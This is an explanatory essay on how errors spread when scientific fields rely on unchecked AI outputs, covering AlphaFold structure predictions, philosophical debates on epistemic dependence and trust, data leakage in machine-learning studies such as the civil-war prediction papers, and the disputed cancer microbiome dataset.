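# How errors spread when scientific fields rely on AI outputs they cannot check

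## What it means to rely on AI outputs that nobody can check

Researchers in many fields now work with results that come from artificial intelligence (AI) instead of measurement or reading, such as predicted molecular structures, labels on thousands of documents, and summaries of papers that nobody on the team has opened. In drug discovery, for example, a chemist looking for a compound to block a certain protein needs to know the protein's three-dimensional shape, because the compound has to fit into a pocket on its surface. If no laboratory has measured that shape, the chemist can download a prediction from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that computes a protein's folded structure from its amino acid sequence, and use a computer to try a large library of compounds against the predicted pocket. Months later, a laboratory tests the best few compounds, but the experiment does not test the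 predicted structure. If none of the compounds binds, the chemist cannot easily tell whether the compounds were poor or the predicted pocket does not exist.

Some real scientists work like the imaginary chemist. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, describes scientists who mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value for further modelling, with experiments coming much later. Whether that is reasonable depends on what kind of errors the predictions contain and what stops anyone from finding them.

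### Models, training and ground truth

In machine learning, a model is a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model on a set of examples, called the training set, compares each output with the correct answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Developers measure accuracy on examples held back from training, called the test set, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorizing them. The correct answer, established independently of the model, is called the ground truth. For AlphaFold, the ground truth is a structure determined by experiment.

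A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to continue text. Chatbots, literature-search tools and research assistants run on LLMs. A likely continuation can still be false, and a plausible output with no basis in fact is called a hallucination. The standard example is a reference to a paper that does not exist. Models that predict protein structures hallucinate too. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) discusses AlphaFold 3, which sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Rathkopf argues that better training will not eliminate such errors. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible amino-acid sequences of length 100, and no realistic training set could determine the correct output for all of them.

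### Why outputs go unchecked

Sometimes an AI output cannot be checked. Weather forecasters produce ensembles, which are sets of possible futures, and SEEDS, a generative model that Rathkopf also examines, typically produces 512 possible futures at a time. Two weeks later, anyone can compare the ensemble as a whole with the actual weather, but that does not check each member. Each member depicts one way the weather might go, so it is wrong if it depicts a physically incoherent state, such as a temperature and a pressure that cannot occur together, but not merely because something else happened. There are too many such combinations for anyone to write a test for each, and the developers of SEEDS concede that they cannot rule such members out.

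More often a check exists but takes too much work. A structural biologist could measure the chemist's protein, but that would be a separate project. Experimenters have determined roughly 300,000 protein structures, while AI systems have predicted more than 200 million. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, sees the same imbalance in papers, reviews and surveys. Producing a plausible paper used to take so much labour that the labour itself acted as a rough filter. AI has reduced the labour of producing papers, but it has not reduced the labour of verifying them by as much, and every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument for themselves. Audits are a partial remedy when there are many outputs. Researchers check a random sample against ground truth to estimate how many outputs are wrong, but they still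 do not know which ones.

Other AI outputs go unchecked even though checking them would take little effort. Looking up whether a cited paper exists takes a minute, yet invented references get into print. This comes from a mostly sensible habit. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) observed in *Epistemic Dependence* that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the result matters and something about it looks suspicious. A fluent AI output rarely looks suspicious. The chemist can make the same mistake, since AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, but a user in a hurry may not look at it.

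### Random and systematic error

Suppose a model's output for case *i* is off by *b* + *eᵢ*, where *b* is a systematic error that is the same in every case and *eᵢ* is a random error that scatters around zero with standard deviation σ. If a researcher averages *n* cases, the error in the result is *b* plus the average of the *eᵢ*. That average has a typical size of σ/√*n* if the random errors are independent across cases. With σ = 10 and *b* = 3, the random part shrinks to 1 with 100 cases and to 0.1 with 10,000, but the systematic part stays at 3. More data can even do harm, because the result looks increasingly precise while it settles on the wrong value.

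This calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρσ², which for positive ρ never falls below ρσ². With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the typical error levels off at about 4.5, however many cases the researcher adds. Correlated errors arise when several outputs, models or studies have a common source. Rathkopf makes the same point about SEEDS, arguing that hallucinated members do little damage to a forecast provided they are not too common or too correlated.

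The chemist is using one structure and one pocket, so errors can't average out, and either a random or a systematic error can ruin the search. Across the field, the two kinds of error have different effects. If a hundred groups work on a hundred proteins and the errors are random, some groups fail and the others are fine. But if the model tends to predict compact structures for loose regions, all hundred groups inherit the same distortion, and agreement among them is no sign that they are right.

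### Depending on people

Scientists relied on results they could not check long before they had AI. Hardwig describes a layman, B, who believes a claim because an expert, A, says it is true. B has not done the inquiry, may lack the ability to do it, and may not understand A's evidence. But B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for the claim. Hardwig's central premise is that this is enough to make B's belief rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

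He then argues that scientists are in B's position with respect to each other. His example of this epistemic dependence is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors, who measured about 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of them would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

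But the chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a crystallographer had measured the chemist's protein, the chain would end there. With a predicted structure it ends with nobody, because nobody has examined this protein. People do have a record of the model's performance on other proteins, but for Hardwig, reasons to trust a source are not evidence for what the source reports. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes this and argues that we can keep Hardwig's picture of mutual dependence and avoid its paradoxes by giving up the "no-evidence thesis". That seems right, and it helps the chemist, because a good record makes it more likely that the next prediction is correct, and it is hard to see what else one would want from evidence.

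### Depending on computations

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that dependence on computers is a new kind of dependence. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. His argument assumes that most scientific simulations run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. No one person in a large physics team understands everything either, but Humphreys saw the cause there as division of labour, which he considered very different from the source of opacity in computation.

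Humphreys had simulations in mind. Some machine learning models, such as linear regressions and decision trees, are quite easy to inspect, but deep neural networks like AlphaFold are worse than simulations in one respect. As Rathkopf notes, it is unclear whether their individual parameters represent anything, so nobody can trace an error to a faulty part. Neither the chemist nor AlphaFold's developers could explain why the model put the pocket where it did. But a crystallographer could find out whether the pocket exists without understanding any of the parameters. The opacity Humphreys describes prevents scientists from checking a model's reasoning, but it does not affect whether they can compare its output with ground truth.

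Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, build on that gap. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine: a good cup from a reliable machine raises the chance of a good cup tomorrow, and a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. In computational reliabilism the process is a computer simulation. Since nobody can survey its steps, the grounds for calling it reliable have to come from outside, and Durán and Formanek name four:

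- verification and validation, meaning tests of whether the code solves the mathematical model correctly and whether the results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which asks whether models of quite different construction agree
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they rate as weak on its own

The chemist's prediction does well on validation, because AlphaFold's predictions match experiment closely for many proteins, though not equally well for all. Verification gives it less support, because a trained network does not implement equations from physical theory that a programmer could check the code against. On robustness, agreement between models is evidence of truth only if the models differ enough, and predictors that share training data may share errors. AlphaFold 3's developers, for example, trained it partly on the predictions of an earlier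 AlphaFold model. Rathkopf points out that a history of success supports future success only where the new conditions resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter, and judging that takes knowledge of the subject. A chemist whose protein is unlike anything in the test set therefore has a much weaker case for relying on the prediction than AlphaFold's reported accuracy suggests.

### Whether anyone is answerable

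Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that reliability is the wrong thing to ask for, or at least not enough. Koskinen reports and shares the view that collaborative science depends on trust, because colleagues cannot double-check everything. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, so only someone who can answer for their conduct can be trusted. Ordinary instruments fit this view, because a biologist who does not understand a microscope trusts the people who built it and do understand it. Nobody understands an essentially opaque model well enough to take full, informed responsibility for how it works, yet scientists depend on it as they used to depend only on colleagues. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe current practice well but never separate trust from reliance.

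The worry is partly practical. Koskinen remarks that a scientist will notice when an image classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but not an equally serious error that is less conspicuous. The chemist's non-existent pocket would be an error of the less conspicuous kind. AlphaFold's developers can answer for how they trained and tested the system, but not for this pocket. Koskinen grants that opacity is harmless where the AI only suggests hypotheses and scientists justify them separately. That exception covers the claim that a given compound binds, which the laboratory tests directly, but not whatever the chemist or anyone else concludes about the protein from the predicted structure in the meantime.

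Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that to rely on an opaque system, scientists need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context at hand, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers. They do not need someone who understands its inner workings. On this account, scientists still have to trust other people, but they trust those who tested the system rather than those who built it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, likewise denies that trust in AI-based science requires full transparency. By contrast, Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, maintains that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

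Some of this disagreement is about what counts as new, which matters little to the chemist. Ortmann has the better argument on whether reliance can be reasonable, since people used aspirin responsibly for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But that argument depends mostly on the words "in the context at hand". If nobody has tested the model on the relevant kind of protein, the chemist has no tester to trust, and Koskinen is right to call the reliance blind.

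The latest exchange is about how much scientists must know about a model's failures. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objected in 2026 that scientists can use a model rigorously only if they know how and why it goes wrong, which is generally impossible with deep networks. Rathkopf replies that scientists should assess the whole workflow, not just the model. AlphaFold 3, for example, generates many candidate structures and ranks them using a separate component trained to predict error, along with penalties for physically implausible features such as extensive overlap between atoms of different chains. The developers then tested the pLDDT scores on proteins outside the training set and found that low scores identify disordered regions. These checks require mature knowledge of the subject, though not the ability to trace an error to its origin, and Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may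 be impossible to build where such knowledge is missing.

Durán and Formanek acknowledge that the tests used to show a model is reliable must be reliable too, and so must whatever supports those tests. They say they cannot answer the question of where this chain ends. For the chemist, it should end in measured structures that were not used to train AlphaFold.

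## Data leakage: why reported accuracy can be false

When nobody can check a model's individual outputs, the case for relying on it rests mostly on its score on a test set. Researchers can get that score wrong, often through data leakage. Leakage occurs when a model gains information during training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its measured accuracy too high. An engineer who puts a leaky model into a product will probably notice, because the product will perform worse than the model did in testing. But in ML-based science, which uses a machine-learning model's performance or outputs as evidence for a scientific claim, the score can be the whole finding. The scientist may never put the model to use, so the error can go undetected.

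### How held-out data measure accuracy

The simplest way to get a test set is to hold back a random part of the data. Researchers with few cases often prefer cross-validation. For example, they split the data into five equal parts called folds, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. The average score estimates how the model would do on new cases, provided that no information about the test cases influenced the model before testing and that the test cases resemble the cases the scientific claim is about.

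Researchers can easily let the test cases influence a model without noticing. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, illustrates this with pure noise. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 random numbers for each patient in place of real measurements. No model can do better than 50% on new patients. But in a sample of 50, the correlation between a random measurement and the illness varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14, so some of the 5,000 will correlate quite well by luck. If the researcher keeps the top 2%, or 100 measurements, each has a correlation of at least about 0.33 in one direction or the other. One such measurement separates the ill from the healthy by only about 0.7 standard deviations. Adding up all 100 separates them by about 7, because the gap between the groups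 grows a hundredfold while the scatter within each group grows only tenfold.

The researcher now runs cross-validation on the 100 chosen measurements. Data from the ten patients in each test fold helped determine which measurements were chosen, so the chance correlations hold for those patients too. Even a crude model, which gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient in the training folds, appears to be wrong only a few per cent of the time. On a new patient, it would do no better than a coin toss. The researcher can fix this by choosing the measurements again in each round, using only the four training folds. The estimated error then comes out near 50%, which is correct.

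Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, fitted a watermelon with a cap of electrodes made for recording brain activity, cut the recording into 40 one-minute trials and gave each trial a random label. Using the test trials to choose features raised a classifier's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Tuning the classifier's settings on them raised accuracy from 50.5% to 77.6%.

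### Three families of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leaks into eight types, which fall into three families. Four of the types are failures to keep the training and test data apart:

- **No test set.** The researcher scores the model on the same cases it trained on. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, includes a 2001 review of research on family relations in which all 15 papers had this fault.
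- **Preprocessing the training and test data together.** A researcher with few ill patients may add copies of them to balance the data. If this happens before the split, copies of one patient can land on both sides.
- **Selecting features on all the data**, as in the example with 5,000 random measurements.
- **Duplicates.** The same case appears twice in the original dataset, once in each part after the split. The Princeton list has an example from toxicology.

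The second family has only one type, illegitimate features, which are inputs the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. Splitting the data correctly does not prevent this kind of leakage. Korkmaz (2026) demonstrates this with simulated patients in *bioLeak*, software that checks biomedical models for leakage. The models are scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model with legitimate but nearly useless inputs scored 0.54. When Korkmaz added one feature computed from the outcomes themselves and kept the same correct split, the AUC rose to 0.92. Only someone who knows the subject can say which features are legitimate, so Kapoor and Narayanan do not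 subdivide this family.

In the third family the test data come from the wrong population, so the score is about something other than the claim:

- **Temporal leakage.** A model meant to forecast trains on data from later than the cases it is tested on. Shuffling yearly records before the split is enough to cause this.
- **Non-independence.** Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had images of the same patients in both parts. Proteins of one family that end up on both sides of a split cause the same trouble for models that predict protein function.
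- **Sampling bias.** A study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, though earlier writers did not, because it also creates a spurious link between inputs and outcome and makes the score too high. Whether a test set is leaky therefore depends on the paper's claim. For example, the same patients can appear in both the training and test sets if the claim is about future visits by those patients. So nobody can rule out leakage by inspecting the code without knowing what the paper claims.

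### How many papers have leaks

In a 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's list had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

These counts are not a prevalence rate, and Kapoor and Narayanan call theirs a lower bound. They had no systematic sample, partly because different fields use different words for the same mistake. Some of the reviews examined a single paper that somebody already suspected. Where the list gives the number of papers reviewed, the share with errors ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Most reviewers read only the text of the papers, which misses errors in the code. The totals also depend on what counts as an affected paper. *Leakage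 and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), the preprint of the 2023 article, reported a higher total, 329, from fewer reviews. It counted all 62 papers in a review of radiology, whereas the 2024 list counts 16 of them. A paper with a leak may still have reached a true conclusion, even though its evidence does not support that conclusion.

*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of prevalence because it used a random sample. It examined 101 of an estimated 1,585 papers published between 2019 and 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Four had designs that did not call for a separate test. Of the other 97, 24 did not test on unseen data, and seven described their methods too vaguely to tell. About a quarter therefore had the most elementary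 of the eight types of leakage, with a sampling error of roughly plus or minus nine percentage points. The audit did not cover the other seven types. It also found no improvement in the papers' overall quality across the five years.

Khan and colleagues found a much higher rate in emotion recognition. They reviewed 101 well-cited papers that used DEAP, a public dataset of brain recordings from 32 people who each watched 40 music videos and rated their feelings. They found that 88 of the papers had at least one of four faults that leak test data into the model. Only two of the 37 papers that reduced the number of features clearly did so using the training data alone. They worked mostly from the published text and had to make judgement calls, and highly cited papers may differ from the rest. Even so, the result would still be alarming if they had misjudged many of the 88 papers.

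### The civil-war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted to know whether published conclusions still held once the leaks were removed. They chose civil war prediction, where political scientists had come to believe that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression. Logistic regression is a decades-old method that takes a weighted sum of features, such as a country's income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy, and converts it into a probability. The complex models included random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

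Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between 2016 and 2021 and found 124, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. They went through the code of all 12 and found errors in four. These four, all published in leading political science journals, were the only ones of the 12 that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression.

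The earliest paper, by Muchlinski and colleagues in 2016, had a test set in which more than 95% of the values were missing. Of the model's 90 variables, 70 had no values there. Researchers commonly fill such gaps by imputation, estimating each missing value from the values that are present. Muchlinski and colleagues imputed the training and test data together, and they let the imputation program use the outcome, war or peace, as one of its inputs. The program filled the gaps in the test set with values typical of war in the war cases and of peace in the peace cases, so the model predicted the outcomes from values derived from those same outcomes.

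The leak also explains why random forests seemed so much better. For variables such as the share of agricultural exports in the economy, the imputed values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range. A random forest can learn that a value inside a narrow range means peace. Logistic regression can only learn that war becomes more likely, or less likely, as a value rises, so it gained less from the leak. A leak can therefore raise one method's score more than another's, and make two methods that perform equally well appear different.

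Kapoor and Narayanan checked the explanation by simulating 2,000 cases with one feature that averaged one standard deviation higher in war than in peace. With complete data, no model could classify more than about 69% of such cases correctly. They then deleted values at random, imputed them in the same faulty way and trained a random forest. Its measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

The error also affected two of the other papers. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) took their data from the imputed file that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, though they did not use the test set with 95% missing. About 17% of the file's values had been missing, and the filled-in ones already contained information about the outcome, so no later split could separate training from test data. In 777 rows the original dataset did not record whether a war had begun, and the imputed file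 coded them as peace. Neither Wang's paper, which was a published critique of the 2016 study, nor a second critique identified the imputation error, and it was still there when Muchlinski and colleagues released revised code in reply.

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues in 2019, used illegitimate features. Its inputs included other researchers' codings of whether a civil war was in progress, and an estimate of the war's duration that existed only where there was a war. The paper also compared its models with a weak baseline, a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. A rule that repeats last year's outcome is right 97.5% of the time, and after correction none of the models beat it.

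The table shows the best score in each group of models before and after correction. The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives the share of correct predictions.

| Study | Leak | Complex models | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Joint imputation using the outcome | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reuse of the imputed data | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
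| Wang | Reuse of the imputed data | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Features that encode the outcome | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

After correction, the advantage over logistic regression in Wang's study fell from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, logistic regression scored higher, at 0.80 against 0.77. They do not offer the corrected scores as good estimates of how predictable civil wars are. The test set is missing 95% of its values, which makes it a poor test however carefully someone fills them in.

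Twelve papers is a small sample, but it is hard to believe that the errors fell on exactly those four by coincidence. Leaks produce striking results, which are easier to publish. Small test sets can mislead in a similar way even without a leak. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One of them tested its models on only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that result.

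### Which leaks matter most

The civil-war scores fell by as much as 0.3, but many leaks affect scores far less. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested 2,047 public datasets, all tables in which each case had one of two possible outcomes. Roth analyzed each dataset once correctly and once with a single deliberate leak, then calculated the difference in AUC. The median dataset had about 1,900 cases and 18 features.

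| Leak | Average inflation of the AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling or similar preprocessing on all the data, without using the outcome | 0.005 or less |
| Selecting features on all the data, with fewer features than cases | 0.001 |
| The same, with more than one feature per ten cases | 0.018 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, computed on all the data | 0.021 |
| Duplicates between training and test data, at a rate of 10% | 0.013 to 0.026 |
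| Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.016 to 0.045 |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time | 0.023 |

The most insistent textbook warnings are about rescaling data with statistics from the whole dataset, such as subtracting its average instead of the training data's average. Roth finds that this barely matters. Choosing among models by their test scores matters much more, and it inflated the score in 92% of the datasets. This error belongs to Kapoor and Narayanan's first family, but they don't list it as a separate type. One form of it is picking the best of ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, which selects the luckiest run. Roth's two experiments on seeds gave different sizes for the effect, but it had almost disappeared in datasets of 5,000 cases or more. When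 the choice was among ten configurations, a gain of about 0.035 remained even at 100,000 cases. Roth attributes nearly all of that gain to real differences between the models, which would make it legitimate.

Khan and colleagues measured a much larger effect than these averages. Researchers who work with DEAP often cut each one-minute trial into short segments to get more data. All the segments of a trial have the same label and look much alike, so if a researcher shuffles them before the split, the training data will contain near-copies of the test cases. With whole trials, a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar cases was right about 53% of the time. With six segments per trial it seemed right more than 90% of the time, and with 60 segments nearly always. When Khan and colleagues kept each trial's segments together, accuracy stayed near 52% however many segments they used.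 The watermelon data showed a similar pattern. Of the 101 papers in the DEAP literature, 58 appeared to have made this mistake.

The two sets of results are compatible. Roth also found that duplicates do the most harm to models that memorize individual cases, such as unrestricted decision trees and classifiers of the kind Khan and colleagues used. They do much less harm to logistic regression. Small datasets made the inflation worse. Copying rare cases before the split inflated the AUC by 0.25 with 50 cases and by 0.07 with 2,000. Feature selection did little harm on typical tables, but it inflated the AUC by as much as 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as cases. The textbook example has a hundred features per case.

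The damage seems to depend on how much information the leak gives the model about the outcomes of particular test cases. An average over the whole dataset gives almost none, while a near-copy of a test case with the same label gives away nearly the whole answer. Roth's reassuring result on preprocessing therefore does not cover the civil-war studies, even though imputation is a kind of preprocessing, because the faulty imputation used the outcome and filled in a great many missing values. None of Roth's experiments tested that combination. The closest one replaced categories with their average outcome, which inflated scores several times more than any preprocessing that ignored the outcome.

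The ranking may not carry over to images, text or brain recordings, because Roth tested only tables, mostly tidy academic ones. The figure for data that change over time comes from only 14 datasets. Roth also planted every leak on purpose, and accidental leaks could be larger. The older warnings about feature selection are still the better guide for a scientist with a few dozen patients and thousands of gene measurements.

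### Model info sheets

Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that leakage is common because the usual reporting standards don't cover it. Their remedy is the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that researchers fill in for themselves or submit with a paper. General reporting checklists are mostly used to check whether researchers have described something, but on the info sheet researchers must argue that the test data never interacted with the training data, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about.

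Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four civil-war papers. They report that the sheets would have revealed the leak in each paper, although nobody could have found any of the leaks by reading the papers. This is easy to believe for two of them. Kaufman and colleagues would have had to defend using records of ongoing civil wars to predict civil war. Muchlinski and colleagues would have had to describe how they filled in missing values in the test set, and a reader with some training in machine learning would have objected.

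It is less clear that the sheet would have caught the leak in the two papers that reused the imputed file. Their authors split the data after downloading it and could have stated in good faith that the two parts were kept separate. To answer correctly, they needed to know how someone else had made the file, and Muchlinski and colleagues had not released the code for that step. The sheet would have caught the leak only if it prompted them to ask how the file was made. Kapoor and Narayanan also knew what was wrong with the four papers before they tried the sheets on them. A fairer test would give completed sheets to reviewers who do not know whether there is an error.

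Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the paper's code and data, and that a wrong answer may reassure reviewers who would otherwise have been suspicious. Of the 101 papers on software defects that Destefanis and colleagues audited, only 19 linked to their code. In fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much machine learning, subtle leaks could get past the sheet. The sheet also helps only if reviewers act on what they read. Khan and colleagues found most of the faults in the DEAP papers from the published text alone, yet those papers had all passed peer review.

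## One flawed dataset, many agreeing studies

Two later civil-war studies inherited an error because their authors downloaded a faulty file. In cancer research, at least a dozen studies inherited errors from a single dataset, which Poore and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020. They claimed that nearly every type of cancer has its own microbiome, a characteristic community of bacteria and viruses. If so, doctors might be able to detect a cancer and identify its type from traces of microbial DNA in a patient's blood.

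The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of genetic sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. Sequencing machines produce short fragments of sequence called reads. TCGA's founders wanted to study human genes, but a tumour that contains bacteria will yield some bacterial reads too. Poore and colleagues took 17,625 samples from 33 types of cancer and set aside the reads that TCGA had already matched to the human genome. They used a program called Kraken to compare the remaining reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes, which gave them a table of how many reads each sample contained from each of 1,993 genera of microbes. They then trained machine-learning models to identify the type of cancer from the table, and most were 95% to 100% accurate.

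Researchers could check the models' predictions against the patients' diagnoses, but they had no such check for the table itself, because nobody had independently measured which microbes were in the tumours.

### Human DNA counted as bacterial

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because many of the models relied on organisms that nobody had found in humans, including some that live in the sea or in extreme environments. They re-analyzed the data and found two errors, which they reported in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*.

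The first concerns the reads left over after the human ones were supposedly removed. Matching reads to a genome is imperfect, and TCGA had used older, incomplete versions of the human genome. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three types of cancer with a newer, complete version, they found that 15% to 51% were human, or 1.4 to 3.3 million reads in an average sample.

These reads should have matched nothing in a database of microbes. But the database included many draft genomes, some of which contain stretches of human DNA under a bacterium's name. It also left out the human genome, so Kraken could not match human reads correctly. To demonstrate the effect, Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from one bladder tumour with all the *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016. About 1.43 million pairs of reads matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads were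 human. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of matches fell to 10,792. With a database of finished bacterial genomes and the human genome, only one read matched *Streptococcus*.

Even slight contamination can inflate bacterial counts. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain that the human DNA in bacterial genomes usually consists of sequences repeated many times throughout the human genome. If a bacterial genome contains just one such sequence, tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from a human sample can match it. The team, which includes several of the 2023 critics, recounted 4,550 of the original samples and found that half of the published counts were at least 56 times too high.

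### Artificial values for each cancer

The second error, not the inflated counts, explains why the models were so accurate. Sequencing centres use different equipment and procedures, which creates non-biological differences between samples. Poore and colleagues tried to remove these differences through an adjustment known as normalization, using a procedure called Voom-SNM. Because zero has no logarithm, the procedure adds a small amount to every count before converting the counts to logarithms. It then estimates and subtracts the variation from nuisance variables, such as the sequencing centre, while trying to preserve the variation linked to a variable the researcher cares about.

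*Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, shows how normalization created a false signal. Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 had no reads from this virus, and the other had two. All 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, an adrenal tumour, had none. After normalization, 71 of these 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the dataset had a value that low or lower. A model could therefore label every sample at or below 3.078874655 as an adrenal tumour. This rule would find 90% of the adrenal tumours, and about half of the samples it flagged would be adrenal tumours, although these make up less than 0.5% of the dataset. No rule based on the raw counts could do this, since all but one of them were zero. In the version of the data that Poore and colleagues had filtered most strictly for contamination, the shrimp virus was the most important feature in the model for adrenal cancer.

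Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether such values could explain the results in general. They chose samples and genera whose raw counts were all zero, so that the raw table contained no information, and filled in the corresponding normalized values. They used the original code to train a model for each of 32 cancer types on 12,803 tumours. The median model correctly identified 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models had an AUC at least as high as that of the published ones.

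This is data leakage, and as with the imputed civil-war file, no later split into training and test sets could have exposed it.

### The authors' reply

Twenty-one researchers, including the leaders of the original study, defended it in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They correctly point out that they never gave the normalization program the cancer types. They set it to preserve the sample type, meaning whether a sample came from a tumour, healthy tissue or blood. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), a critical blog post, had left this out, and its author added a correction.

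But the point is no defence of the models that distinguished tumours from healthy tissue, because those models had to predict sample type. The normalization program therefore had the outcome as an input, like the imputation program in the civil-war study. In head and neck cancer, all 906 samples had zero reads from the virus *Mulikevirus*, yet after normalization the healthy tissue had lower values than nearly all of the tumours.

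The models that distinguished one cancer from another must have received information about cancer type indirectly. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) suggest a route in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*. All the adrenal tumours were sequenced at one centre, the University of North Carolina, so adjusting for the centre affected all of them together. This is probably not the full explanation, because several other cancers also came only from that centre and did not get the same values. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the normalization went wrong, but their experiment with the all-zero table does not depend on knowing. If models can identify cancers from a table that contained only zeros before normalization, the normalization must have added the information.

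Sepich-Poore and colleagues also trained separate models on each sequencing centre's samples, once with raw counts and once with normalized values. They found that the two sets of models were about equally accurate and relied on similar microbes, and concluded that normalization did not bias the data. However, if the artificial values came from adjusting for differences between centres, a comparison within one centre is the wrong test for them. The result does show that raw counts differ between cancers, but tumour microbes may not be the reason, because samples from one sequencing centre still came from different hospitals and parts of the body.

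The blog post's author tried to remove those influences from the original counts, using healthy tissue from the same organs as a control. After this correction, a model picked the right cancer from 16 types 6% of the time. Always guessing the most common type would have been right 11% of the time. The author concedes that the correction was strict. Healthy tissue next to a tumour may contain the same bacteria as the tumour, so the correction could erase a real signal.

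Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human DNA in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, or about 1%. Removing every genus with an affected genome did not change the accuracy of models trained on raw counts. This weakens the claim that contaminated genomes explain the differences between cancers. But the counts could still be hugely inflated, because a great many reads can match a single repeated human sequence. The 1% may also be too low. In another database, a more sensitive program that the researchers developed for the same article found more than twice as many contaminated genomes as the program that produced the 1% figure.

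They attribute the fall in the counts mainly to the newer human genome, which nobody could have used in 2020 because it did not yet exist. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it does not make the original counts correct. If the number of reads counted as bacterial collapses when someone removes human DNA more thoroughly, most of those reads were human, whichever step of the original analysis was to blame.

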